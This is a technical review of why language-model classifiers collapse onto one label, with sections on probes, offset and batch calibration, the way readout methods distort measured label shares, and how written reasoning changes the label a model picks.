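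### Linear probes

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from these numbers, leaving the model unchanged. For each label, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, using weights learned from labelled examples of the task. It then picks the label with the highest sum. The model computes its word scores in much the same way from its final hidden state, but its weights come from learning to predict text.

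A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where one property never varied, so learning it could not help. Probes could still predict the property from the models' hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never access.

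A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this by training probes on random labels, which a probe can only get right by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity, which is one reason researchers prefer them to more flexible classifiers.

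### Probe, label logits and whole strings in Qwen3.5

Yan and colleagues compared a probe with the model's own scores at the same point in the prompt, just after the tag that opens the answer. They trained the probe on logic problems in one wording and tested it on 1,000 differently worded problems with the same number of steps. The label logits are the model's raw scores for the label tokens. The whole-string score covers every token in the label and in the closing tag after it.

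Accuracy on the reworded problems was as follows:

| Model | Probe | Label logits | Whole string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 66.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.4% | 56.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.0% | 57.4% | 33.3% |

The reworded problems are a better test than the originals, whose wording partly reveals the answer. On the original problems, the 9B probe reached 97.2% accuracy, but a simple classifier that saw only word frequencies reached 64.0%. On the reworded problems, that classifier fell to 38.1%, close to chance, while the probe still reached 83.0%. In a separate check, probes that Yan and colleagues trained on random labels scored between 30.4% and 34.1%.

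The 9B model's hidden states therefore contain a good deal of information about the answer. But the probe learned from labelled examples, and the model's own scoring did not. The probe could outperform that scoring by combining the hidden-state values in a way the model never does. To test whether the correct answers can also be recovered from the collapsed scores, Yan and colleagues needed a correction too simple to learn the task.

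### Two offsets fitted without labels

Their correction adds a fixed number, or offset, to each label's score. It works like this:

1. Score all three labels on a set of problems, without using the gold labels.
2. Choose a target share for each label. Yan and colleagues used one third each.
3. Set one offset to 0, because adding the same number to every label changes nothing. Two offsets remain.
4. Try many pairs of values for these two. For each pair, find the label shares q(y) that the corrected scores would produce, and keep the pair that minimises Σ (q(y) − target(y))².
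5. Freeze the offsets and apply them to new problems, choosing the label with the highest corrected score.

For one reworded problem whose gold label is "true", the 9B model's scores were:

| Value | "true" | "false" | "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-string score | −5.89 | −6.18 | −3.49 |
| Offset | +3.25 | +1.55 | 0 |
| Score after correction | −2.64 | −4.63 | −3.49 |

Before the correction, "unknown" led "true" by 2.40, so it was about 11 times as probable. With the offsets, "true" beats "unknown" if it trailed by less than 3.25, and "false" does if it trailed by less than 1.55. Here "true" trailed by 2.40 and "false" by 2.69, so only "true" overtakes "unknown".

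In this example, the correction moves "true" from second place to first, although the paper's introduction states that it cannot alter how the model ranks the answers to a given prompt. A fixed offset cannot change how problems are ordered by the gap between two answers' scores. If "true" scores higher relative to "unknown" on one problem than on another, it still does after the correction. Because the offsets are the same for every problem, the corrected answers can differ between problems only if the model's own scores differed.

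### How much the offsets recovered

Yan and colleagues applied the method to their synthetic logic problems and to three existing datasets: FOLIO, ProofWriter (deduction problems in ordinary language) and ANLI (inference pairs that people wrote to fool models). They always fitted the offsets on items separate from the test items.

| Test set | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded logic | Qwen3.5-2B | 33.3% | 38.1% |
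| Reworded logic | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 57.0% |
| Reworded logic | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3% | 60.2% |
| ProofWriter | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 65.3% |
| ProofWriter | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.4% | 67.8% |
| ANLI (round 2) | Qwen3.5-4B | 47.8% | 57.1% |
| ANLI (round 2) | Qwen3.5-9B | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| FOLIO | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.5% | 56.5% |
| FOLIO | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.8% | 63.8% |

Another table in the paper gives 44.5% and 57.4% for the 4B model on ANLI, so its gain there was either 9 or 13 points. On ProofWriter the method also raised OLMo-2-1B from 36.2% to 56.6% and Llama 3.1 8B from 33.3% to 47.7%.

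On the reworded logic problems, the correction fixed 371 of the 9B model's wrong answers but made 102 right answers wrong. Before the correction, nearly all the right answers were to "unknown" problems, so the model's recall for "unknown" fell from about 100% to about 69%, while its recall for the two definite labels rose from 0 to about 56%. The gains were smaller on harder variants. Accuracy after correction was 51.5% on problems with inverted rules and 46.7% on a stress test built with a different random generator.

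The researchers needed only 25 unlabelled problems to fit the offsets. The 9B model then averaged 58.0% on reworded logic and 67.5% on ProofWriter, and its accuracy improved with all 30 random samples of 25 that they tried on each task. A method that learned to solve the problems would need far more examples, along with their answers.

### Checks for label counts and word overlap

On balanced data, a correction could spread the answers evenly over the three labels without getting more of them right. Yan and colleagues tested for this with a permutation check, which shuffled the corrected answers among the problems. For the 9B model on ProofWriter, the shuffled answers were right 33.3% of the time on average, and 95% of the shuffles fell between 30.4% and 36.3%. The unshuffled answers were right about 68% of the time, so the scores clearly depended on the individual problems.

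That dependence might still come from shallow cues, such as words that the premises and the question share. On the 576 ProofWriter items that the word-frequency classifier got wrong, however, the correction raised the 9B model from 36.6% to 65.1%. This makes simple word matching an unlikely explanation, although a model could use subtler cues that the classifier misses.

On the 645 reworded logic items that the classifier got wrong, the same model improved only from 46.8% to 59.4%. Its starting accuracy was high because it answered "unknown" to nearly everything, and "unknown" was the right label for almost half of this subset. Offsets chosen to give each answer one third of the predictions therefore don't match the true label shares. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the correction lowered accuracy on subsets of this kind from 46.8% to 38.6% on average over three regenerated test sets.

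### Models and tasks without recovery

The 9B model gained nothing from offsets on ANLI, where it had not collapsed and was already right 63.8% of the time. Offsets fitted on 25 items lowered its average accuracy to 62.0% and helped in only 6 of 30 samples.

The correction failed on Pythia, an older family of models. Pythia-12B answered "true" on 85% of the reworded logic problems, and its accuracy was 33.8% after the correction. On ProofWriter, the correction changed its accuracy from 34.3% to 33.5%. Pythia-12B and Qwen3.5-9B both gave one label most of the time, but only Qwen's scores contained information about the correct answers.

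Yan and colleagues conclude that the correction can recover evidence only when probes find the answer in the hidden states and the raw predictions have collapsed or lean strongly to one side. Results from Pythia-12B suggest that these conditions are not sufficient. On the synthetic logic problems, a probe was 13 points more accurate than the model's own string scores, a difference too large to be chance. The hidden states contained some information about the answer, but offsets could not recover it from the scores.

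### Contextual, PMI and batch calibration

Offset correction is a calibration method. For a fixed set of labels, most calibration methods subtract a reference value from each label's log-probability, and they differ mainly in where that value comes from.

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, replaces the input with something meaningless:

corrected score = ln p(y | x, C) − ln p(y | "N/A", C)

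Here x is the input and C is the rest of the prompt. In practice they average the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder. With their film-review prompt, "N/A" got 61.8% for "positive", so a review that gets 60% now counts as negative because it scores lower than an input with no review.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more probable an answer becomes once the model sees the question. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, used it to deal with answers that are improbable only because of their wording. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 rates "USA" above "Canada", but rates "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". Their version compares the full question with a short neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:":

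corrected score = ln p(y | x) − ln p(y | lead-in)

As a check, Holtzman and colleagues also scored labels from the lead-in alone. With a fixed set of labels, this method always picks the same label, so its answers collapse by construction. On CB, a three-way inference dataset, that label was right for only 8.9% of items. Their PMI correction changed GPT-3's accuracy on CB by between −1.8 and +5.4 points, depending on model size.

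Batch calibration uses real inputs as the reference. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, subtract each label's average score over a batch of M unlabelled inputs:

corrected score = ln p(y | x, C) − (1/M) Σ ln p(y | xᵢ, C)

About 10 inputs were enough for good results. Zhou and colleagues also explain that "N/A" can be a poor reference for inference tasks because two "N/A" texts match, so the model leans towards "entailment". The correction then pushes real items away from that label. The table shows accuracy on three-way inference tasks for PaLM 2-S, the smallest of the three Google PaLM 2 models they tested, with one example per label in the prompt.

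| Dataset | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 68.5% | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| CB | 45.7% | 29.6% | 78.2% |
| ANLI (round 2) | 40.4% | 38.4% | 50.2% |

With the larger PaLM 2-L, contextual calibration did help on MNLI (from 72.8% to 79.5%) and on ANLI (from 58.4% to 65.4%), though batch calibration again did slightly better.

### Repairs in 45 collapsed conditions

Guo and Yuan compared these methods on prompts with eight examples and two label words. Of the 86 conditions they could test, 45 had collapsed. They counted a condition as rebalanced if each label word got between 20% and 80% of the answers.

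| Method | Reference | Returned to balance |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | "N/A" and similar inputs | 16 of 45 |
| Domain-context | random words from the task's texts | 16 of 45 |
| PMI (their version) | the same sentence without examples | 4 of 45 |
| Batch | average over the test batch | 45 of 45 |

Their PMI uses a reference that changes with each sentence, unlike the original. It also subtracts whatever the model could infer about the sentence without examples, which may be why it performed so badly. It unbalanced five of the 41 previously healthy conditions, while contextual calibration unbalanced two.

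Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45 conditions. Guo and Yuan treat this as a sign of a bias that ignores the input, but it is weak evidence, because subtracting the average puts the cut-off in the middle of the scores, which usually splits the answers fairly evenly even if the scores are pure noise. Accuracy is a better test. Batch calibration restored it in 36 conditions, but in the other nine the corrected scores had no information about the sentence.

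The additive model also explains why contextual calibration so often failed. Guo and Yuan calculated what fraction of a model's preference was reproduced by meaningless inputs such as "N/A". Among the 38 most severe cases, contextual calibration never worked when this fraction was below 55% (18 cases), and it worked in four of the five cases at 80% or more. If "N/A" reproduces only half of the preference, calibration leaves the other half in place, which can still determine every answer. With circle/square, the fraction was 95% for Llama-3, and calibration reduced "circle" from 100% of answers to 49%. For iLLaDA it was 61%, and "circle" stayed at 100%.

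With four labels, the gap between the methods widened. Batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed conditions, while contextual calibration repaired only 49. Correcting for answer length did not help. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) divide out the effect of length before subtracting a content-free reference. Guo and Yuan tried this on 15 collapsed conditions, and it repaired none. When Yan and colleagues averaged the 9B model's scores over tokens instead of adding them, the model's answer was still "unknown" 99.9% of the time.

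### Skewed predictions on system logs

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tested whether calibration could account for lopsided answers in a practical task. They asked two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, whether short extracts from computer system logs were anomalous. Half the extracts were. Each prompt contained either no examples, two fixed examples, or three similar past incidents with their correct labels. Testing both models with all three prompt types on four datasets gave 24 configurations. They called a configuration skewed if the model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the extracts anomalous.

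| Prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Similar incidents | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Calibration hardly changed the total, but retrieving similar incidents removed the skew completely. Patel and colleagues infer that retrieval has an effect that correcting a fixed label preference cannot reproduce.

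Retrieval does give the model new evidence, the correct labels for similar cases, but the result does not rule out a fixed preference in the other 16 configurations. Batch calibration moves the cut-off to the average score, and a few extreme scores can pull the average far from the median. If 90% of extracts have scores close together and 10% have much lower ones, about 90% will still be above the cut-off after the correction. Offsets chosen to match the known 50% rate would have removed most of the skew, and the resulting accuracy would have shown whether the scores contained the answers. Patel and colleagues compared only the number of skewed configurations.

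### What if the label frequencies are unknown?

Yan and colleagues balanced all their main test sets and set the target shares to match. They acknowledge that their results do not extend to data with uneven or unknown label frequencies, and that estimating both the frequencies and the offsets from the same unlabelled scores is an open problem. Under the additive model, this is hard because a label can score highest either because the classifier is biased toward it or because it is usually correct.

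Offsets can greatly reduce accuracy if they assume the wrong label shares. Suppose "unknown" is right for 90% of inputs, and "true" and "false" for 5% each. Offsets that force an even three-way split can reach at most 43.3% accuracy, even with perfect evidence, while a model that always answers "unknown" gets 90%. In general, the highest possible accuracy is 1 minus the total variation distance between the assumed and real label shares. When Yan and colleagues varied the assumed shares around one third, the 9B model still gained at least 24 points on reworded logic and 29 on ProofWriter, so small errors in the assumed shares are tolerable, at least for this model.

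Batch calibration has no explicit target, but a skewed batch can reduce its accuracy too. Suppose 90% of the items in a yes/no task are "yes", and the evidence for "yes" averages +1 on "yes" items and −1 on "no" items, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The average over the batch is 0.8, so batch calibration labels everything below 0.8 "no", including 42% of the "yes" items. Its accuracy is 61.8%, compared with 84.1% for a cut-off at 0.

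How much this matters depends on how well the evidence separates the labels. Batch calibration worked very well on CB, where one label is rare. Still, when Zhou and colleagues used labelled data to choose how much of the average to subtract, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 83.9%, the largest improvement among their 13 tasks. Using a small labelled sample is a sensible precaution before relying on calibrated labels.

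### From string scores to chat answers

Yan and colleagues conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that the model had no evidence for the right one, and their results support this. The results give less support to their stronger claim that many apparent failures of reasoning are "expression failures masking intact internal logic". The corrected 9B model was still wrong on about 40% of the reworded logic problems, and its accuracy was 23 points below the probe's. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to distortions that vary from item to item, which a fixed offset cannot correct. On some problems, for example, a model might give much of its probability to a word such as "yes" that is not among the permitted labels.

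Scoring whole answer strings also caused part of the collapse. For the 9B model, comparing only the first token of each string gave 56.8% accuracy without any correction. Adding the later tokens lowered accuracy to 33.3%, so those tokens must have heavily favored "unknown". For the 4B model, the corrected string scores (57.0%) were barely better than the uncorrected label logits (56.1%). In these two models, the offsets therefore mostly undid a problem that whole-string scoring had created. The 2B model had already collapsed at the first token, and it gained the least from the correction.

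Chatbot users see a written reply rather than string scores, and the reply may phrase the answer in a way that matches none of the scored strings. A correction that works on scores may also fail when a model generates text. Guo and Yuan applied the contextual correction while their diffusion models generated answers, and it cleanly repaired only four of 96 conditions, though some of the 96 had not collapsed before the correction.

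Yan and colleagues suggest that their results could help explain why chain-of-thought prompting works, since written reasoning spreads a deduction over many tokens instead of one label. They predict that collapse should shrink as evaluation moves from single-token answers to free-form ones, but they call the connection speculative and did not test it. Under the additive model, reasoning might strengthen the evidence until it outweighs the preference, but it might also change the preference itself.

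## How reading out the answer changes the measured label shares

Researchers test whether reasoning changes a model's label preference by comparing direct answers with answers that follow written reasoning. They often take the direct answers from token scores and the reasoned ones from generated text. Changing the readout method can itself change the label, so reasoning may explain little of any difference between the two sets of answers.

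### One reply and four readouts

Suppose a problem has the premises that every lamp in the hall is brass and that Mara's lamp is in the hall. The question is whether Mara's lamp is brass, so the gold label is "true". A hypothetical model outputs, "The statement is true. It first seemed unknown, because no sentence describes Mara's lamp directly."

At the answer slot, the model gave "The" a probability of 0.90. It gave 0.04 to "un" (the first piece of "unknown"), 0.03 to "true", and 0.01 to "false". After "un", it gave "known" a probability of 0.60, because words such as "unclear" were also possible.

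| Readout | What the program compares or finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| First-token score | "un" 0.04, "true" 0.03, "false" 0.01 | unknown |
| Whole-string score | "true" 0.030, "unknown" 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.024, "false" 0.010 | true |
| Constrained JSON | after the opening `{"label": "`, "false" 0.45, "true" 0.40, "un" 0.15 | false |
| Parsed text | the last label word in the reply | unknown |

A person would read the reply as "true". The first two readouts compare the probabilities of openings that the model was unlikely to write, without using the reply. The third adds a request for JSON, which changes the context and therefore the probabilities. The fourth finds a label that the model mentioned only to reject.

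The JSON readout here uses constrained decoding, which permits only tokens that can lead to a valid answer. At each step, the program removes all other tokens and rescales the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), summed over the permitted tokens s

At the original answer slot, this would raise "un" from 4% to 50%, with 37.5% for "true" and 12.5% for "false". After choosing "un", the program must continue with "known", although the model assigned a 40% probability to other endings. The result is "unknown", even though "true" is the more probable complete answer.

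*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that this distortion depends on how much probability the model gives to valid continuations, and that it builds up over successive tokens. The paper proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained answer with the draft in view. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model.

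### First-token scores and written answers

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers on MMLU. They told four chat models to reply with a single letter and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply.

| Model | Readouts disagreed | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
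| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Part of the problem was that the answer letter often wasn't the first token. The Llama 2 models began with a space token, and Gemma usually began with "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead helped only slightly.

The written answers also showed less option bias than the first-token scores, except for Mistral-7B, whose written and first-token answers usually agreed. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the written answers were less biased even than first-token scores corrected with a method from Zheng and colleagues. Some of the option bias measured in chat models therefore came from first-token scoring.

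Newer models still give different answers under different readouts. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested eight readouts on ten models that predicted people's answers to political surveys. It presented the options as letters or full text, in the original or reversed order, and used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistent a model's answers were across these four versions. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with first-token scores, 0.74 with constrained JSON and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, kappa did not exceed 0.34 with any readout.

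### Asking for JSON

Asking a model for JSON can change its answer even when the software does not enforce the format. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, used 31 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree". When the prompt was "Pick a word", 41% of the answers were "serendipity". Adding a request to reply only in JSON raised this to 64%. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so the request mainly made answers that were already the most common even more common. Enforcing the format had almost no further effect.

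These were open choices, and a classifier with three labels may react differently. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether an emotional story influenced eight models' decisions to approve or deny a request. The story changed outcomes by −0.8 percentage points in free text and −0.5 points in JSON, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The format hardly altered the story's effect, but this comparison does not show whether it altered the overall share of approvals.

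JSON can also improve the readout when it comes after the reasoning. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reused the same free-form reasoning on a last-letter puzzle and changed only how the model gave its final answer. Switching from unconstrained plain text to constrained JSON raised accuracy for all six models, by 3.9 to 8.4 points.

### Extracting a label from reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, software has to find the final answer in a long text that may mention every option. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied several extraction rules to the outputs of five reasoning models. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more options.

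| Extraction rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An exact phrase such as "The answer is X" | 15.3% |
| An option letter in brackets | 47.2% |
| A requested answer field | 52.6% |
| The last single capital letter | 66.8% |
| Many variations on "the answer is X" | 68.4% |
| Answer regeneration | 77.0% |

Requesting an answer field also required changing the prompt. On the original MMLU, the choice of extraction rule changed the distribution of answers and even the ranking of the models.

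Answer regeneration, proposed by Jo and colleagues, gives the model its own reasoning followed by "Answer:" and takes a new, short answer. On MMLU, Gemma 3 1B regenerated answers from Qwen3-32B's reasoning with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B did it. Gemma 3 1B is much smaller, so most of the information must have come from the reasoning rather than from the model solving the question itself. But Qwen3-8B raised the score for R1-Llama-8B's reasoning from 68.8% to 72.5%, so a stronger model may read the text better or contribute some knowledge of its own. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated answer sometimes differs from the one the model originally stated.

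Other researchers use a language model to extract the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compares people's readings of 1,000 replies from eight models with the answers that software extracted. When the prompt required a fixed format, agreement with the human readings, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.98 for both search patterns and xFinder, a model trained to extract answers. With chain-of-thought prompting, agreement fell to 0.84 for search patterns and 0.90 for xFinder.

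xFinder's main error was assigning a label to replies that the human readers considered invalid. Molfese and colleagues constructed 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another. The larger version of xFinder recognised only 1.9% of them as invalid. In another test with replies that chose no option, the smaller version still assigned a label to as many as 96.9%. About 23% of those labels happened to be correct, roughly what guessing among four options would achieve. An extractor like this can add its own label preferences to those of the model under study. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) reduces one part of this risk by hiding the question from GPT-4o, its extractor, so that GPT-4o cannot answer it.

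The program that checks answers can itself collapse. Jo and colleagues tried xVerify, a model trained to judge whether answers match, on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. xVerify accepted 0.0% of the answers from four of the five reasoning models, although simple string matching marked at least 35% of them correct.

### Replies outside the label set

A reply may contain no permitted label, or contain one in a broken format. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small models on 150 requests, each with five rewordings that kept the content. Some of the original prompts asked for a bare label or a single choice, but their reworded versions often drew conversational prose. About 22% of the replies to these reworded prompts contained the correct label, and Liu and Meng place the other 78% outside the answer space. These two groups cover all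 the replies, with no separate count of valid but wrong labels, so the 78% may include some of those errors.

In other cases the label stays the same and only the format breaks. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight models to sort 4,000 news articles into four topics and return JSON with two supporting fields. One rewording of the instructions cut Llama 3 8B's share of replies with readable JSON from 94.7% to 14.8%, but a more lenient search for the label found that it still matched the original prompt's label on 82.7% of articles. In one reply from Qwen2.5-7B, the label "Sports" was correct, but a missing pair of brackets in another field made the JSON invalid. OLMo 3 7B's labels, however, matched on only 20% to 35% of articles.

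Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, separates malformed output from wrong labels. Rostami uses "in-context collapse" to mean a fall in accuracy with more worked examples in the prompt, a broader term than answer collapse. On a balanced four-way image task, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 94% with no examples to 44% with 16. All of its replies were still valid labels, so parsing errors cannot explain the fall.

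LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B's accuracy fell from 72% to 4% with eight examples, and its malformed replies increased sharply. Malformed replies reached 90% to 98% in this model and SmolVLM-500M. The 4% accuracy also suggests that the model wasn't always giving the same valid label, since that would score 25% on this task. Qwen2-VL-2B gave valid replies, so its errors were wrong labels, but label counts are still needed to determine whether it favored one of them.

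### How software can create false collapse

The simplest way that reading out the answer can change the label shares is by counting unparseable replies as a default label. Suppose a balanced test set has 300 items labelled "true", "false" or "unknown", and 90% of a model's replies are unparseable, equally often for each gold label, while the other 30 are all correct. If the program records every unparseable reply as "unknown", that label receives 280 of the 300 predictions, or 93.3%, and kappa is only 0.10. The confusion matrix looks close to collapse, even though the model may have had no preference for "unknown".

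Assigning random labels to unreadable replies can hide collapse. If a model answers "unknown" in every readable reply but a quarter of its replies are unreadable, random labels would reduce the measured share of "unknown" to about 83%. *ABCD* (2026) assigns a random answer when all its extraction rules fail. This rarely happened for most models, but the main rule failed on about 20% to 30% of replies from two DeepSeek models, largely because of problems such as missing spaces, and those replies depended on fallback rules.

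When a tokenizer splits a label word into several tokens, the first token's score can include the probability of other words. In the lamp example, the first-token score for "unknown" also included the probability of "unclear". If a tokenizer starts both "neutral" and "negative" with "ne", both labels get the same first-token score. Some interfaces also return only the 20 most probable tokens, as Ahnert and colleagues note, so a label may have no score. A program that treats the missing score as zero may never choose that label.

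Whole-string scores include every token, but they can favor a label because of its later tokens, as happened with "unknown" in Qwen3.5-9B. They also depend on how the answer is phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) addresses this by scoring several paraphrases of each answer and using the best one.

Reasoning may also hit the length limit before the model states a label. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Jo and colleagues found that 2.8% to 6.8% of reasoning texts were unfinished, mostly because the model had begun repeating itself. The best rule found no answer in 43.6% of Qwen3-14B's unfinished texts. A letter-based rule failed to find an answer in only 7.8% of R1-Llama-8B's unfinished texts, but 65.7% of them produced a wrong answer. A rule that rarely fails to find an answer may therefore be picking up stray letters. Truncation is not always a serious problem. *In LLM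 Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) found almost no unparseable replies in most of its maths tests, except for one model on hard problems with limits of 128 to 512 tokens.

Keyword searches can make a model appear to consistently prefer one label when it doesn't. If a model ends its replies with "I chose from true, false and unknown", a search for the last label word always returns "unknown". Jo and colleagues' search for the last single capital letter would also match the word "A" at the start of a sentence, making the model appear to prefer option A.

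### Why the usual comparison is confounded

With direct prompting, researchers can read the label from the first token's scores, but a chain-of-thought response usually begins with reasoning, so they parse the label from the text instead. If the label shares then differ between the two prompting methods, the cause could be either the reasoning or the change in how the label is read.

The measured benefit of reasoning can depend heavily on how the answer is read out. For Qwen3-32B on MMLU, Jo and colleagues report 78.4% accuracy without reasoning, based on option probabilities. With reasoning, accuracy is 82.1% using the best extraction rule, a gain of 3.7 points, and 87.1% using regenerated answers, a gain of 8.7 points.

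Molfese and colleagues' averages for eight models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, show the same problem:

| Prompt | Accuracy, search patterns | No answer found by patterns | Accuracy, xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 57.7% | 0.6% | 58.0% |
| Chain of thought | 57.6% | 8.2% | 60.3% |

Reasoning appears to make no difference when answers are read with search patterns, but with xFinder it appears to add 2.3 points. The failures also affect label shares. In a three-way task with these failure rates, counting every failure as "unknown" would add 8.2 points to that label's share under chain-of-thought prompting but only 0.6 under the fixed format. Reasoning would then appear to increase the preference for "unknown" even if it had no effect on the labels the model actually gave.

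### Crossing reasoning with readout

A better design uses every readout both with and without reasoning. The nearest existing model is Ahnert and colleagues' survey experiment, and *QSTN* (2025), an open software framework, supports token scores, constrained answers and free text for the same questions. For a three-way classifier, the procedure could be:

1. For each item, have the model write its reasoning once and save the text. The direct condition has no reasoning. A reasoning model needs its reasoning switched off for this condition, or the comparison is meaningless.
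2. Add the same answer prompt in both conditions and obtain a first-token score, a whole-string score, a constrained JSON answer and a free-text answer. Any request for JSON should come after the reasoning so that it cannot change it.
3. Repeat the procedure with the labels in three rotated orders, so that each label appears once in each position. Use at least two sets of label words, such as true/false/unknown and yes/no/undetermined.
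4. Record invalid replies separately and have people read a sample from every condition without knowing the gold labels.

Two reasoning conditions, four readouts, three orders and two wordings make 48 combinations. For 300 items, the model has to write only 1,800 reasoning texts, because all four readouts can share each text. Sharing the texts also prevents random differences in reasoning from being mistaken for effects of the readout.

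*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) usefully separates correct answers, wrong answers, replies with no extractable answer, and requests that failed or timed out. For measuring label bias, it helps to divide the replies without an extractable answer into truncated reasoning, refusals, conflicting labels and answers outside the set. Label shares should be calculated as a percentage of all items. If 78 of 100 replies are "unknown", 7 have other labels and 15 are invalid, the share of "unknown" could be anywhere from 78% to 93%, depending on what the invalid replies meant, so it is unclear whether the model meets an 80% threshold.

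The following invented shares of "unknown" show why all the combinations are necessary:

| Readout | Direct | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token score | 90% | 55% | −35 points |
| Parsed text | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

A study that compared direct token scores with parsed answers after reasoning would report a fall in label share from 90% to 50%, but 30 of those 40 points come from changing the readout alone. Reasoning lowers the share by 10 points when measured from written answers and by 35 when measured from token scores. The Stuart–Maxwell test can check the change in label shares within each row. If users will see written answers, the 10-point change is the relevant one.

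## How written reasoning changes the choice of label

Written reasoning can change the label even when the readout stays the same. A label preference can affect both the reasoning the model writes and the answer it gives afterwards.

### Two steps from input to label

With chain-of-thought prompting, the model first writes reasoning z from the input x, then picks a label y from both. The overall probability of a label is:

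p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

A label's overall probability is a sum over every reasoning text the model could write. A single run uses only one of these texts, so its label may differ from the label with the highest overall probability.

Suppose a logic problem has the gold label "true". The table shows how often a hypothetical model's reasoning reaches each conclusion, and which label the model then gives.

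| Conclusion of the reasoning | Frequency | Answers "true" | Answers "false" | Answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 50% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| false | 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| unknown | 40% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Overall, the model answers "true" 45% of the time, "false" 9% and "unknown" 46%, so "unknown" is the most probable label. But the reasoning reaches "true" 50% of the time and "unknown" only 40%, so "true" would be the most probable label if the model always followed its reasoning. If the reasoning instead reached "unknown" 60% of the time, "unknown" would be the most probable label even if the model always followed it.

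The additive model of evidence and preference explains why reasoning can do more than a fixed offset. After reasoning, a label's score is:

score(y, x, z) = evidence(y, x, z) + preference(y)

The preference may stay the same, but the evidence now depends on the written reasoning z, which differs for each input. Suppose "unknown" has a preference of 3, and the direct evidence on a problem whose correct answer is "true" wrongly gives 2 to "false". An offset could correct this answer only by shifting the scores on every other problem towards "true" as well. Reasoning that works through the premises could raise the evidence for "true" to 6 on this problem and the evidence for "false" to 6 on the next.

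Reasoning can also produce misleading evidence, or change which label the model prefers by mentioning one label repeatedly. It could therefore reduce collapse, shift the preference to another label, or make the model choose its favored label more consistently.

### Reasoning that supports an existing preference

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested whether models write reasoning that supports the answer they would have given without it. They used multiple-choice questions and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They treated the probabilities each model gave the options when it answered directly as its initial belief, and counted that belief as strong when one option had most of the probability. The model then wrote its reasoning, and four other language models voted on which answer that reasoning supported.

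The main analysis used Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. When the model's initial belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer reasons to reject the other options, and more often supported the initial answer. The quality of the reasoning also had less influence on the final answer.

These results are correlations. A model may write little about an easy question because little is needed, and it may be right to keep its answer. But questions that Mistral-7B confidently got wrong also tended to stay wrong, so easy questions cannot be the whole explanation.

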